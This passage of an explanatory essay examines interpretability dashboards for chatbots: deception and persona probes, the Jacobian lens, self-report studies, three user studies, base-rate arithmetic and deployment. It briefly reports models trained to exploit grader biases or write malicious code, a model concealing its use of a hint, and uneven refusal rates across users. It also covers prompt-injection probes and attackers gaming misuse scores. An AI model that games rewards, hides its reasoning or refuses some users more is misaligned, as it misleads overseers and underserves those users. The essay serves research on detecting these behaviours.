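Their steering experiments help show whether these directions concern the chatbot's own conduct. When the model judged whether the assistant in a transcript was deceptive, adding a deception direction to the activations for the transcript moved its judgement towards "yes". The researchers also added the direction while the model wrote its own answers. On the role-playing test, another model rated these answers about as deceptive as those written without it. The direction for high stakes gave a similar result on real conversations. The deception direction seems to represent deception as something to recognise in a text, and there is little sign that it controls whether the model deceives. However, each rating averaged only 24 answers, and nobody compared the other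 model's ratings with human ones.

### Words the network is ready to say

Persona vectors and probes can only find traits that researchers thought to look for. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026, describes a method that starts with the network's whole vocabulary. For each layer, it estimates how a small change in the activations would affect the words the network says now or later. Averaging these effects over a thousand prompts gives a table of numbers, J, for that layer. To read some activations h, the researchers compute

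softmax(W · norm(J·h)).

J·h approximates the effect of h at the last layer, and norm rescales the result. W then turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores to proportions that add up to 1. The highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words the network is disposed to produce, even if it never produces them in this conversation. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens, and they call the part of the network's representations that it picks out the *J-space*.

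Some of these words look like a system model in the strict sense. The researchers compared a base model with the same model after assistant training and found signs that the trained one was monitoring its own behaviour. "Fictional" appeared when it played a character other than Claude, "BUT" when the researchers had begun its answer in a way that went against its preferences, and "damn" when it failed to suppress a thought it had been told not to have. These readings depend on what the model itself is doing, whereas an ordinary flattery or deception direction could respond to anybody's words.

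The method also found signs of faults the researchers already knew about. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed the words "secretly" and "trick". In one trained to exploit biases in the systems that grade models during training, it showed "reward" and "bias".

Untrained people can read a list of words more easily than a score on an unfamiliar scale, but the words can be ambiguous. For example, "fictional" also appeared when a model recognised that it was in an evaluation and that the situation was invented. If the word appeared on the sign that Viégas wanted for switches between fact and fiction, a user with a real emergency might not be able to tell whether the answer was a story or the model had treated their question as a test.

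The J-space also covers only part of what the network does. According to Anthropic, a model that can't use it still speaks fluently, recalls simple facts and interacts normally, but loses its more complex reasoning. If a chatbot flatters people without reasoning about it, the flattery might never appear in the J-space. The lens misses many concepts that take more than one token to name, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

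The paper compares the J-space to the "global workspace" in a theory of human consciousness, but takes no position on whether the model has experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space* likewise concludes that the results don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

### Asking the chatbot about itself

If chatbots could report their own states accurately, users wouldn't need these instruments. Some evidence suggests they can. Felix Binder and colleagues found in 2025 that models predict their own behaviour better than other models can predict it. Jan Betley and colleagues found in the same year that models fine-tuned to behave in a particular way could describe that behaviour without examples of it in the prompt. In 2026 Jack Lindsey reported that some models can sometimes detect a concept that researchers have inserted into their activations.

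But a model with some access to an internal state may still not report it reliably when asked. Martorell and Bianchi tested this in eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In 100 ten-turn conversations per model, they asked the model after each turn to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. They compared the ratings with readings from linear probes for the same four states, taken before and after the question.

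The ratings were only weakly related to the states before the question. Even for the combinations of model and state with a statistically significant positive relationship, the probe reading before the question explained only 2.0 percent of the variation in the ratings, while the reading after it explained 13.6 percent. Asking for a rating typically shifted the reading by about three standard deviations, and a question about the length of the last answer shifted it just as much. More tactful wording is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

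Steering a model along a probe's direction changed its rating as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations, so the ratings were not arbitrary. But they were not specific, since in only 9 of the 32 was the rating more closely related to the probe for the state being rated than to the probes for the other three. A model's rating of itself was related almost as strongly to its rating of the user as to its rating of "the assistant", so its ratings of itself and the user may both partly reflect the mood of the conversation. Larger models' ratings did not track the earlier state any better.

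The study is limited as evidence about a dashboard because it covers moods, not honesty or sycophancy. A probe for happiness may also measure only how happy the text sounds. If so, the result is worse for self-report, because the model's ratings hardly matched even the tone of the answer it had just written.

Asking a model about itself can fail on questions of fact as well as mood. Huang and colleagues at Transluce found that their activation decoder could reveal when a model had used a secret hint to reach its answer, even though its answers did not disclose this when they asked. Binder's and Betley's results suggest that a chatbot's reports about its general behavior may be more reliable than its reports about what has just happened inside it, which is what a dashboard is supposed to show.

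### What users can check

Users can tell whether the chatbot has their age right, but they have no independent way to check its intent. If the chatbot is deceiving them and the gauge reads "honest", they will see nothing wrong on the screen.

False alarms are just as hard for users to recognise. Suppose one answer in a thousand is deceptive, and a warning light comes on for 90 percent of deceptive answers and 5 percent of honest ones. This detector would do far better than Bajwa and Poesio's did on the role-playing test. In 10,000 answers, the light would come on for 9 of the 10 deceptive ones and about 500 honest ones, so roughly 98 percent of the warnings would be false. A user who could check each warning might tolerate this, but one who can't will either learn to ignore the light or lose trust in a chatbot that is nearly always honest.

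Users can test some of a chatbot's behaviour without a dashboard. They can look up a court case it cites, or start a new conversation, state the opposite opinion and see whether the advice changes. But these tests only check the chatbot's answers. They can't show whether a gauge of its intent was right, because a false statement may be an honest mistake.

Researchers are better placed because they can create cases where they know the truth, as Gurnee and colleagues did by training models to misbehave. This only partly solves the problem, since a fault deliberately trained into a model may look different inside the network from one that arose by accident.

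The difference would also affect how dashboards improve. If many people used one, some would correct its guesses about their age or country, which would help the provider find out which gauges were wrong. Nobody outside the laboratory could supply such corrections for deception or sycophancy, so the accuracy of those gauges would depend on tests that users never see.

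## Do ordinary users gain from the display?

People can like a display without benefiting from it. Someone planning a holiday might enjoy seeing a chatbot guess their age correctly, trust it more, and so follow its advice to take a ferry that doesn't run. To find out whether a display helps, researchers have to measure separately whether people like it, how it affects their trust, whether it improves their calibration, and whether they make better decisions. Calibration is how closely a person's expectations of the chatbot, or their reliance on it, match how it actually behaves.

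Three studies have tested dashboards with users. In 2024, Chen and colleagues tested TalkTuner, which shows users the chatbot's model of them. In 2025, Karny and colleagues tested Neural Transparency, which forecasts a custom chatbot's traits. *Multi-Turn Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) tested a display that changes during the conversation.

| Study | Participants | What the display showed | What the researchers compared |
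|---|---|---|---|
| TalkTuner | 19, mostly students and researchers | The chatbot's model of the user | No display, display only, and display with controls, all used by the same people |
| Neural Transparency | 80, recruited online | Traits forecast from the system prompt | No display and a display, used by different people |
| Multi-Turn Neural Transparency | 246, recruited online | Six traits of the chatbot | No display, a fixed display and one updated after every message, used by different people |

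Participants in all three studies liked the displays, but the studies had conflicting results on trust. In the largest study, people who saw the gauges agreed with them more, but that alone doesn't show that they understood the chatbot better. None of the studies measured whether anyone made better decisions.

### What TalkTuner's users noticed

Chen and colleagues recruited 11 women and 8 men. All had used chatbots before, most had a background in science or technology, and 10 had a postgraduate degree. Each participant asked the chatbot for advice on an outfit for a friend's birthday party, a holiday itinerary and an exercise plan, using a different interface for each task. They thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers interviewed them at the end.

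The display started with every attribute at "unknown". As the conversation went on, it showed the chatbot's top guess for each attribute with a percentage. In the version with controls, participants could fix an attribute at 0 or 100 percent and have the chatbot rewrite its answer.

Participants strongly wanted to see the user model in future (6.11 on a 7-point scale) and to use the controls (6.00). They were significantly more willing to use the chatbot with the full dashboard than without it. But they filled in the questionnaire only after using the plain chatbot and the version with controls, so these ratings don't show how much they would have liked a display they couldn't change.

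After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education matched what participants had said about themselves 78 percent of the time. The researchers didn't ask participants about their socioeconomic status, so they couldn't check that gauge. Averaged over all turns, including the early ones when the chatbot had little information about the user, the readings were right 70.4 percent of the time for men and 58.6 percent for women.

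The readings for men improved steadily during the conversation, while those for women improved little. Six women had more than four turns with the chatbot, and the display showed three of them as men. One had asked for camping ideas, another had said she enjoyed outdoor activities, and the third had said she didn't own any dresses. Chen and colleagues caution that with so few people the gap may not be statistically significant.

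The gap could mean either that the gauge measured the network incorrectly or that the network's model of the women was wrong. The researchers saw several cases of the second problem, where the reading was wrong about the user but explained the chatbot's answer. For example, one man who hadn't mentioned his gender kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the gauge read "female".

If the same was true of the three women, women have more to gain from the display because the chatbot misjudges them more often. They would also have to correct it more often, and one woman said she felt a little offended at not being understood. Another participant pointed out that a poor user might be uncomfortable having to mark their own status as "low".

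### The biases that participants found

Nearly half the participants noticed biased answers. One had asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and when he set his socioeconomic status towards "low", the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days. Another got much shorter answers after changing the education or socioeconomic setting. Three participants got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male.

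Chen and colleagues had not expected the shortened holiday. The finding is some of the study's best evidence for giving such tools to people outside the field, because users bring questions from their own lives that researchers may not think to test.

However, the participant discovered the shorter trip by using a control, and a gauge alone would not have revealed it. Steering can push the activations further than an ordinary conversation would, so the result doesn't show that the chatbot plans shorter trips when it infers from a user's messages that their income is low. Most chatbots also choose their words partly at random. If TalkTuner did so, a user who regenerated an answer once couldn't be sure that the setting had caused the change.

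Users also didn't want every bias removed. The man who was offered dresses would have welcomed stereotypical advice for men. Chen and colleagues conclude that a good design may need to let users understand and control such behaviour instead of eliminating it automatically.

Ten of the 19 participants linked their trust in the chatbot to the accuracy of its user model. One trusted the chatbot more when its user model was right because "it had a correct opinion on me".

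A correct reading of the user is a poor reason to trust a chatbot's answer. A chatbot can identify a user's age correctly and still invent a hotel. It can even give a worse answer because it has accurate information about the user, as in the tests by Poole-Dayan and colleagues. A dashboard would have shown a correct reading beside these bad answers.

Participants had better reasons when they lost trust. One woman got better answers after setting her gender to male and said it felt as though the chatbot had been filtering what it told her. Another asked why it hadn't recommended hiking when it identified her as a girl. Both were reacting to differences in the answers, which are more relevant to the quality of the advice than the accuracy of the displayed user model.

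### Controls that please without working

High ratings for a dashboard are hard to interpret because people also like features that do nothing. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Vaccaro and colleagues that gave social media users controls for their news feeds. The controls increased users' satisfaction, trust and sense of control even when the controls had no effect on the feed.

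Kosch and colleagues ran two experiments with a sham AI. In one, 369 people solved word puzzles. The researchers told a third of them that an AI would watch them through their webcam and adjust the difficulty, another third that it would adjust the difficulty to their errors, and the rest to expect no adjustment. The difficulty was not adjusted for anyone. People who believed they had the AI's support expected to do better, but their error rate was not significantly different.

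In the other experiment, 100 people solved puzzles with and without the supposed webcam system. They rated their performance higher when they thought the system was helping, but there was again no significant difference in errors.

The researchers' separate steering tests showed that TalkTuner's controls change the chatbot's answers. But participants might have enjoyed sham controls just as much, so their enjoyment and sense of control are not evidence that the real controls helped them.

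A moving display may have a similar effect. Kosch and colleagues cite work by Garcia and colleagues, who added an animation that supported users' mental model of a system. Users rated the animated version's performance higher even when it performed the same or worse.

Medical researchers deal with this problem by comparing a treatment with a placebo. Kosch and colleagues want researchers to test new interfaces in the same way, but their literature search found only four interface studies that had done so. None of the three dashboard studies included a sham display.

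A sham version of TalkTuner could show readings from somebody else's conversation and have buttons that regenerate the answer without steering the network. Some answers would still change, and users might credit the button. If people with the real dashboard found more biases that the researchers could reproduce than people with the sham did, the readings and controls would have helped them. If both groups were equally enthusiastic and found equally little, the novelty of the interface would better explain their enthusiasm.

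### Forecasting a chatbot's traits

To test Neural Transparency, Karny and colleagues asked 80 adults in the United States to write a system prompt for a companion chatbot that would support them emotionally in difficult times. Before seeing any display, participants predicted how strongly the prompt would bring out each of eight traits.

The researchers then showed 42 participants a circular chart of the persona scores, which estimate each trait from the network's activations. The other 38 saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone could chat with their companion for ten minutes and rewrite the prompt.

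The chart has two labels for each trait, 16 in all. The researchers could analyse only 15 of them because no prompt produced a positive score for "toxic". On 11 of the 15, participants' average prediction differed significantly from the average persona score. Participants expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, honest and factual than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic, formal and serious.

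Karny and colleagues describe this as miscalibration with an optimistic bias. But they compared the predictions with the persona scores rather than with the chatbots' replies. If a participant expected a warm chatbot and got one, the prediction would still count as wrong whenever the score was low.

The scales make this likely. Suppose someone predicts an empathy of 0.9 and the display reads 0.5. The top of the scale is set by the most extreme prompt that Claude Haiku wrote, so a chatbot could be very kind to its user and still score 0.5. The researchers also acknowledge that the way they converted coarse ratings may have made the predictions look more extreme than they were.

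Participants were better at judging which prompts would score higher. Their predictions correlated with the scores on all 15 labels (0.68 for empathy). These correlations depend less on where the researchers placed the ends of the scale, and they suggest that people had a reasonable idea of their prompts' effects, even though they disagreed with the display about the size of those effects.

Participants who saw the display liked it, rating its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to use it again at 6.05. But they wrote about as many versions of their prompt as the group without it (an average of 1.64 compared with 1.58), and the two groups' final chatbots had similar persona scores. Participants who saw the display were also no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. They made their trait predictions before seeing the display, so the study can't show whether it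 would have improved them.

The task may have given people little reason to revise. Both groups were very satisfied with their chatbots, and Karny and colleagues suggest that most sensible prompts for emotional support would work well enough. They expect a display to matter more when people have to avoid a specific danger or fix a chatbot that is already misbehaving.

One participant's experience shows how the display could help. This person had asked for truth and honesty, but the chart indicated that the chatbot wasn't prioritizing them, and the chatbot then stated something false. This is only one case, and the scores tracked hallucination less well than any other trait, so the warning may have been a coincidence.

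### Whether the forecast increased trust

After the chat, participants who had seen the chart rated their trust in the chatbot at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13 in the other group. If the chart had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 4 percent of the time (p = 0.042). Karny and colleagues conclude that the display significantly increased trust.

The evidence for an increase in trust is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The group that saw the chart had reported slightly more trust beforehand, though not significantly more. The change in each person's trust did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.437).

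They also made seven comparisons between the groups' questionnaire answers after the chat, counting both final ratings and changes. If the display had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30 percent. The comparisons overlap, so the true chance is probably lower, but a single p-value of 0.042 is still not strong evidence.

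Even a real increase in trust would help users only if they had trusted the chatbot too little before, and this study did not measure how much trust the chatbots deserved.

### Agreement with the gauges

*Multi-Turn Neural Transparency* gives the most direct evidence on calibration. Karny and colleagues recruited 246 US adults for two sessions each, one with an ordinary assistant and one with a role-playing character, in an order that varied between participants. Both chatbots ran on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

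In each session, participants read the system prompt, predicted the chatbot's traits, chatted with it for ten minutes and then rated the traits again. The six traits were empathy, toxicity, romanticness, sycophancy, sophistication and roboticness.

Nobody saw a display in the first session. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned 81 people to continue without one, 85 to see a fixed chart based on the system prompt, and 80 to see a chart that changed after every message. The changing version also had cues that pointed out the largest change and a panel that traced a trait through the conversation.

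The researchers measured calibration by comparing each person's ratings with the scores computed from the network:

error = √[ (1/6) · Σ (rating − score)² ]

The sum covers the six traits, and ratings and scores both range from −1 to 1. If someone's ratings differ from the scores by 0.2 on five traits and by 1 on the sixth, their error is √[(5 · 0.04 + 1)/6] ≈ 0.45. Squaring the differences gives large disagreements more weight. For the main result, the researchers used each trait's average score over the whole conversation.

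People who saw either display had significantly smaller errors than people who saw neither (d = −0.36, p = 0.008). The d value is the difference between the group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. If the errors follow bell curves, a random person who saw a display would have a smaller error than a random person who didn't about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the displays had no effect.

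The changing display did better than the fixed one by a similar amount (d = −0.32, p = 0.037). Having a display mainly helped people who chatted with the role-playing character, whose scores varied more during the conversation.

The problem is that the error measures disagreement with the same scores that the display shows, so people who have seen the display should be better at reporting those scores than people who haven't. The researchers' instructions may have encouraged this by asking participants to rate the "activation level" of each trait.

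Karny and colleagues reply that participants couldn't simply copy the answer, since they had to combine readings from the whole conversation. That does make the task harder, but someone could still do it by remembering the chart and ignoring the chatbot's replies.

One participant, P224, saw the display change but preferred to judge the chatbot's replies by reading them. P224 asked the role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends and becoming an audiobook narrator, found its replies "very kind and empathetic", and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. But the score for empathy was negative after every message and averaged −0.38.

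Karny and colleagues treat this as a failure of calibration, although they say the replies appeared supportive. The disagreement over empathy alone gives P224 an error of at least 1.38/√6 ≈ 0.56. But if empathy means how kindly a chatbot responds, the mistake may be in the gauge rather than in P224's rating.

Another reader, P146, had a fixed chart that showed a mildly empathetic assistant. After the conversation turned to personal finance, P146 found the replies "incredibly robotic and uncaring". The network's scores had also turned negative, although the chart did not show this. So the scores sometimes track a quality that people can recognise in the text.

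### What the scores leave uncertain

The session without displays makes the scores look like a less reliable standard. Before chatting, participants' average error was 0.57 for the assistant and 0.63 for the role-playing character, measured against the scores from the system prompt. After ten minutes of conversation, their error, measured against the average scores, rose to 0.64 and 0.69.

Karny and colleagues infer that reading a chatbot's replies isn't enough to form an accurate mental model of it. The scores may instead measure something different from what people mean by words such as "empathetic" and "honest", in which case people would have less reason to agree with the gauge as they saw more of the chatbot's behaviour. The researchers checked that the scores rose with the level of a trait requested in a system prompt, but that doesn't show which explanation is right.

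Part of the improvement may also come from participants learning from the chart to avoid extreme ratings. If the scores usually fall between −0.5 and 0.5, a person who rated every trait as zero would usually be off by no more than 0.5. That would beat the average participant in the session without displays, even though the person had learned nothing about the chatbot.

Some gauges also barely moved when they were expected to. In simulated conversations with the assistant, messages designed to provoke empathy raised the empathy score by an average of 0.66, but messages designed to provoke sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06. The model may not have flattered the user, or it may have done so without the gauge detecting it.

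The advantage of the changing display over the fixed one needs replication. It was significant for average scores, but not for scores at the beginning or end of the conversation. The researchers chose the average as their main measure because participants were rating the whole conversation, but they hadn't registered their hypotheses before the study.

Participants who never saw a display became more confident in their ability to predict the chatbot, by 0.41 points on a 7-point scale, and their trust rose by 0.27 points. Neither rating rose among participants who saw a display. Karny and colleagues suggest that the displays kept people from becoming overconfident.

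That would be useful, because a user who knows that a chatbot can change is more likely to check what it tells them. But people were overconfident only if their picture of the chatbot was inaccurate, and the researchers judged that picture's accuracy by the same scores.

The result also conflicts with the earlier claim that a display increases trust. But people in one study saw a mostly favourable forecast for a chatbot they had designed, while those in the other chatted with a chatbot someone else had designed, and some of them saw its readings swing from message to message. A display may raise or lower trust depending on what it shows, so an average change in trust is weak evidence of whether a display works.

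### Why better information may not improve decisions

Research on explanations gives some reason for caution. Many earlier tools explained an AI system's recommendations to help people use it. Huang and colleagues report in their review that such explanations can affect people's trust and comprehension but often do very little to reduce over-reliance, or trusting a system's answers even when they are wrong. The explanations also often have negligible effects on how well people perform a task or how well their trust matches the system's reliability.

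This research is less discouraging for displays of the user model, because users can correct a wrong age without judging an argument. When the display shows a reading such as sycophancy, they still have to decide how much of the advice to discount.

People may also rely too much on the display. P234, who had the fixed chart in *Multi-Turn Neural Transparency*, used it to guide their final ratings and decided that the chatbot had matched its prompt very well. Those ratings hardly differed from P234's predictions from before the chat. P234 rated the chatbot as mildly sycophantic, although the network's scores pointed strongly towards honesty on 10 of the 13 turns. The chart had gone out of date, and anyone who trusted it had less reason to notice. Karny and colleagues warn that users could come to rely entirely on these displays to understand how a chatbot behaves.

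When and how a display appears may affect whether people think about it. Huang and colleagues report that explanations are particularly effective when users ask for them or when a system has done something unexpected. *Cognitive forcing functions*, design features that make people stop and think, can also reduce over-reliance. For example, a dashboard could have users judge whether an answer is biased before showing them the chatbot's guess about their politics.

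These findings count against a panel of gauges that is always visible. They fit better with Viégas and Wattenberg's suggestion that some readings should stay hidden until they change suddenly. The cues in *Multi-Turn Neural Transparency* instead highlighted whichever trait had changed most after each message, even if the change was small, so a cue didn't mean that anything unusual had happened.

TalkTuner's tasks came closest to real decisions, since participants left with an outfit, an itinerary and an exercise plan. Chen and colleagues asked participants whether the controls had led to better suggestions, but didn't have independent judges compare the results from the three interfaces. A participant might prefer a longer answer even if it contains more mistakes.

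The woman who preferred the answers she got with the dashboard set to male may well have found a way to get better advice, but she would have to keep that false setting to use it. This might do no harm when she asks for a holiday itinerary, but it could give her the wrong answer to a medical question that depends on her sex.

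## Which audience should interpretability serve first?

None of the three dashboard studies measured whether users made better decisions, but that doesn't settle which audience should come first. Users, developers and safety auditors work under different conditions, so a reading that doesn't help one group may still help another.

| | Informing users | Debugging | Safety auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
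| Who reads | The person in the conversation | Developers who train the model or build a product on it | Safety teams and outside auditors, often with AI agents to help |
| How much time they have | Seconds | Hours to weeks | Days to weeks before a release |
| Whether they can check the reading | Yes for facts about themselves, no for the chatbot's intent | Usually, by reproducing the fault and searching the training data | Partly, by repeating tests and trying other methods |
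| What they can do about it | Correct the chatbot, ignore its answer or leave | Retrain the model, fix the data or rewrite the system prompt | Delay the release or demand a fix |
| What an error costs | Misplaced trust or needless worry for that user | Wasted work, or a fix for the wrong cause | A dangerous model reaches the public, or a safe one comes out late |

Users have the least time and the least power to fix anything, but they can check facts about themselves immediately. How useful that is depends partly on how common the property shown on the gauge is.

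### How rarity changes a reading

If deception is rare, most warnings of it will be false, even from a good detector. Suppose the detector is right 95 percent of the time on both deceptive and honest replies, and 1 reply in 1,000 is deceptive. In 100,000 replies, it gives 95 correct warnings and 4,995 false ones, so only about 2 percent of its warnings are correct.

If a property occurs in a share p of cases and the detector has accuracy a with or without it, the share of alarms that are true is

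p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)(1 − a)).

For an attribute that half of users have, such as being a woman, p is 0.5 and the formula gives 95 percent, so 19 of 20 readings are right even though the detector is no more accurate than before. The user also knows which reading is wrong.

Someone who gets ten replies a day would see a false deception alarm every other day and a true one about every 105 days. With about fifty false alarms for each true one, they would probably have stopped looking at the alarms before a true one appeared.

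An auditor can use the same detector. Checking 5,090 alarms at five minutes each would take over 400 hours, but finding 95 deceptive replies without the detector would mean reading about 95,000 replies. The auditor can also run a second test on the flagged replies. If that test is also 95 percent accurate and its mistakes are independent of the detector's, about 27 percent of the replies flagged by both are deceptive, and a third such test raises that to 87 percent. The three tests would miss about 14 of the 100 deceptive replies. Real tests often make the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

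Google DeepMind uses a similar sequence to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which can closely resemble ordinary security work. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. When the language model handled about 8 percent of prompts, the combination made fewer errors than the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide. The researchers set the threshold mainly to avoid false alarms.

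Gauges of the user model are also less reliable when they flag a rare trait. If only 1 user in 1,000 has some medical condition, a 95 percent accurate probe for it will be wrong about 98 percent of the people it flags. People flagged wrongly can dismiss the reading, but they can't tell whether the error is in the chatbot's model of them or in the gauge. This hardly matters for an ordinary fact such as age or country, because the user can just tell the chatbot the fact.

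### What users see and auditors miss

An auditor testing how a chatbot treats different people has to choose which people to simulate. Ten attributes with four values each give over a million combinations (4¹⁰). Real users supply the combinations that occur in practice, and they know things about themselves that an auditor reading the conversation would have to guess.

In their review of interfaces, Huang and colleagues imagine a user who asks why an assistant keeps recommending low-sodium recipes and shorter walking routes. Their hypothetical tool suggests that the assistant has inferred a chronic health condition from a symptom the user mentioned once in passing. An auditor who saw one of these recipes would find nothing wrong with it, but the user has noticed the pattern across several conversations and knows whether the condition exists.

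Other errors appear only when someone compares many users. For example, Claude had a higher refusal rate for less educated, non-native speakers of English in tests by Poole-Dayan and colleagues. At that rate, a person who asked 20 questions would get about two refusals instead of one and would have no reason to suspect anything. An auditor would need about 190 questions from each kind of user to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of that size at the usual 5 percent significance level, and can run those in minutes.

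Some users are also badly placed to correct a chatbot. Choi and colleagues give the example of an assistant that infers that a user is paranoid and then reinforces the user's unfounded fears. That user might take a gauge reading "paranoid" as an insult, or as proof that the machine is against them. A developer who found the pattern could change how the chatbot treats everyone in that position.

Which audience comes first should depend on what the reading is about. Readings of common facts that users can check should go to users early, because nobody else can check them as easily. Warnings of deception should go only to auditors until false alarms are far rarer. If 1 reply in 1,000 is deceptive, a detector that catches 95 percent of deceptive replies would have to flag fewer than 1 in 1,000 honest replies for even half its alarms to be correct.

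### Whether the aims compete for effort

Even if each audience got its own readings, their needs would conflict if the same few specialists had to build everything. Chen and colleagues divide the work on TalkTuner into finding the user model inside the network, designing the display, and studying how people react to it. Only the first requires the same skills as an audit. An interface designer working on a dashboard would probably not otherwise be auditing models for hidden goals.

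The search itself can serve both aims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the activation decoder Anthropic used to audit Claude Opus 4.6 also reveals traits of the user, such as gender or occupation, when the context implies them. Work on user models has also helped auditors. Huang and colleagues at Transluce fine-tuned their decoder on data about users that Choi and colleagues had collected, and the fine-tuned decoder detects jailbreaks as well as user attributes.

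These examples show that the aims can share a tool, but not how much work remains. Before a decoder that sometimes mentions a user's occupation can serve as a gauge, someone has to measure how often it is right in everyday conversations, choose a threshold and find wording that an ordinary user will understand.

A developer could test whether serving auditors and serving users compete for the same experts by giving an existing audit tool to a small dashboard team and recording how the team spends its time. The two aims would be competing if most of the time went on further interpretability research, but mostly not if it went on design and user tests. The developer could also count the faults that users reported and auditors had missed, since finding them would offset some of the effort spent on the dashboard.

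### What became of the early displays

As of late 2026, no widely used chatbot appears to have shown its users readings of its activations. The three interfaces for lay users in Huang and colleagues' review all came from research studies.

In 2025, Viégas and Wattenberg cited Goodfire and Transluce as evidence that dashboards were feasible. Both organizations have since become best known for developer tools.

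Goodfire launched Ember in December 2024 as a hosted service for reading and steering two Llama models, and its announcement invited AI researchers to use it. Ember also had a chat interface. AI Engineer describes a 2025 conference demonstration in which a speaker gave the model his email address and told it never to reveal the address. The model agreed, then revealed it as soon as he asked. The interface let him select a word in the reply and examine the features behind it. An ordinary user would want to know about such a failure, but here the reply had already exposed it.

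Goodfire withdrew the demonstration interface and the service in February 2026. Two months later it released Silico, which lets researchers and engineers look inside a model and adjust it during training, according to MIT Technology Review's *This startup's new mechanistic interpretability tool lets you debug LLMs* (2026). Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* is written for companies that train or fine-tune their own models. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* reports that Silico costs enterprise customers $1,000 per seat per month, so it is not a product for ordinary users.

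Transluce released Docent in March 2025. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a way to find faults in the behaviour of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps. Docent analyses the written record of what an agent did rather than its activations. 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* describes one use of Docent, which was to find out why OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower than GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, a test of agents. Transluce has continued to study user models, but in research papers.

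Anyone with a browser can explore the internals of some open models on Neuronpedia, an open-source platform that hosts the Jacobian lens, activation decoders and the Assistant Axis. Huang and colleagues note that its tools emphasise details of method, which suits researchers. The tools also don't show people what the chatbot on their phone is assuming about them.

Companies have begun to read activations in products that the public uses. Kramár and colleagues' findings informed the probes that Google runs in Gemini to detect misuse. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes how the Japanese company uses probes to find personal data passing through its AI agents so that it can filter the data out. In both cases, software acts on the probes' readings, and users may never know that those readings exist.

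The move towards developers shows who will pay for interpretability, but it is weak evidence of who would benefit most, because a company can see the savings from repairing a model more easily than the value of correcting a user's assumption.

### Why a display is hard to ship

Outsiders can build a display only for a model whose weights they can run. In Slashdot's *People Should Know About the 'Beliefs' LLMs Form About Them While Conversing*, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain describes how weird it was to watch the dials of a Harvard dashboard turn as he talked to Llama, which has open weights. All three dashboards that researchers have tested with users ran on Llama models for that reason. Only the provider could offer a dashboard for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

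A simple gauge takes very little computation. A linear probe on LLaMa2Chat-13B needs 5,120 multiplications, while the network uses most of its 13 billion weights for every token. TalkTuner's reading probes add a short unfinished sentence for each attribute, which still takes little computation compared with a long answer. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model doing the same job. Goodfire claims a smaller cost reduction at Rakuten, by a factor of 15 to 500.

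Getting the activations takes more work. Companies serve models with software tuned for speed, and vLLM, a popular open-source example, gives no access to the model's internal state. In *vLLM Hook v1*, Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) present an IBM plug-in that captures or changes activations while vLLM runs. They report only a small slowdown by default, but warn that capturing too many states can make the system much slower. A dashboard with four gauges should therefore be practical, but a display that records every layer might not be.

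Upkeep may cost more than computation. Ko and colleagues' plug-in needs a separate configuration for each model and task, and they say the industry releases new models every few weeks. A provider would have to refit and retest its gauges each time. Probes can also fail on inputs unlike their training data. Kramár and colleagues found that existing kinds of probe trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. They designed new kinds that handled long prompts better, and found that training on long prompts instead gave similar results at more than ten times the cost. A dashboard would need probes like these because a user's conversation may start short and grow long.

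A provider may not need activations for some readings. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) compared probes for hallucination with the model's confidence in its own output, which is easier to obtain. In every model with more than 410 million parameters, confidence detected hallucinations about as well as the probes or better. Steering did not correct the errors in any of the seven models tested. The probes' one advantage was that they work before the model writes anything. This is more useful to a program, which could block the answer or look up a source first, than to users, who can't do much with a warning before they see an answer.

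Developers may also be reluctant to show users what they can read inside a model. Viégas and Wattenberg considered the objection that a malicious user could watch the gauges to push a chatbot towards a harmful state more quickly. They replied that a speedometer is worth having even though it tempts some drivers to find out how fast the car will go. This comparison suits a gauge of the user's age better than a misuse detector. If Google displayed its misuse detector's score, an attacker could reword a request until the score fell. Developers probably also want to avoid embarrassment, since a company that displayed "low income" beside a travel recommendation would have to explain why its product had guessed the user's income.

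### Agents that work with nobody watching

A gauge beside a conversation helps only if someone is looking at it. Agents can work for hours while the person who gave them the task does something else, and a warning in the second hour doesn't help someone who comes back in the fourth.

The reading then has to trigger an action by itself. In one use that Ko and colleagues demonstrate, a probe examines an agent's activations before each step and estimates the probability that the next action follows a *prompt injection*, an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a web page or other material the agent reads. The program can let the step pass or flag it.

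False alarms accumulate over a long task. Suppose the probe wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless steps and the agent stops at each flag. If the errors are independent, the agent has only about a 0.6 percent chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 harmless steps without stopping. Raising that chance to 95 percent would require a probe that wrongly flags only about 1 harmless step in 2,000. A second automatic check could reduce the interruptions, as in Gemini, and a developer could examine the remaining flags afterwards in a tool like Docent.

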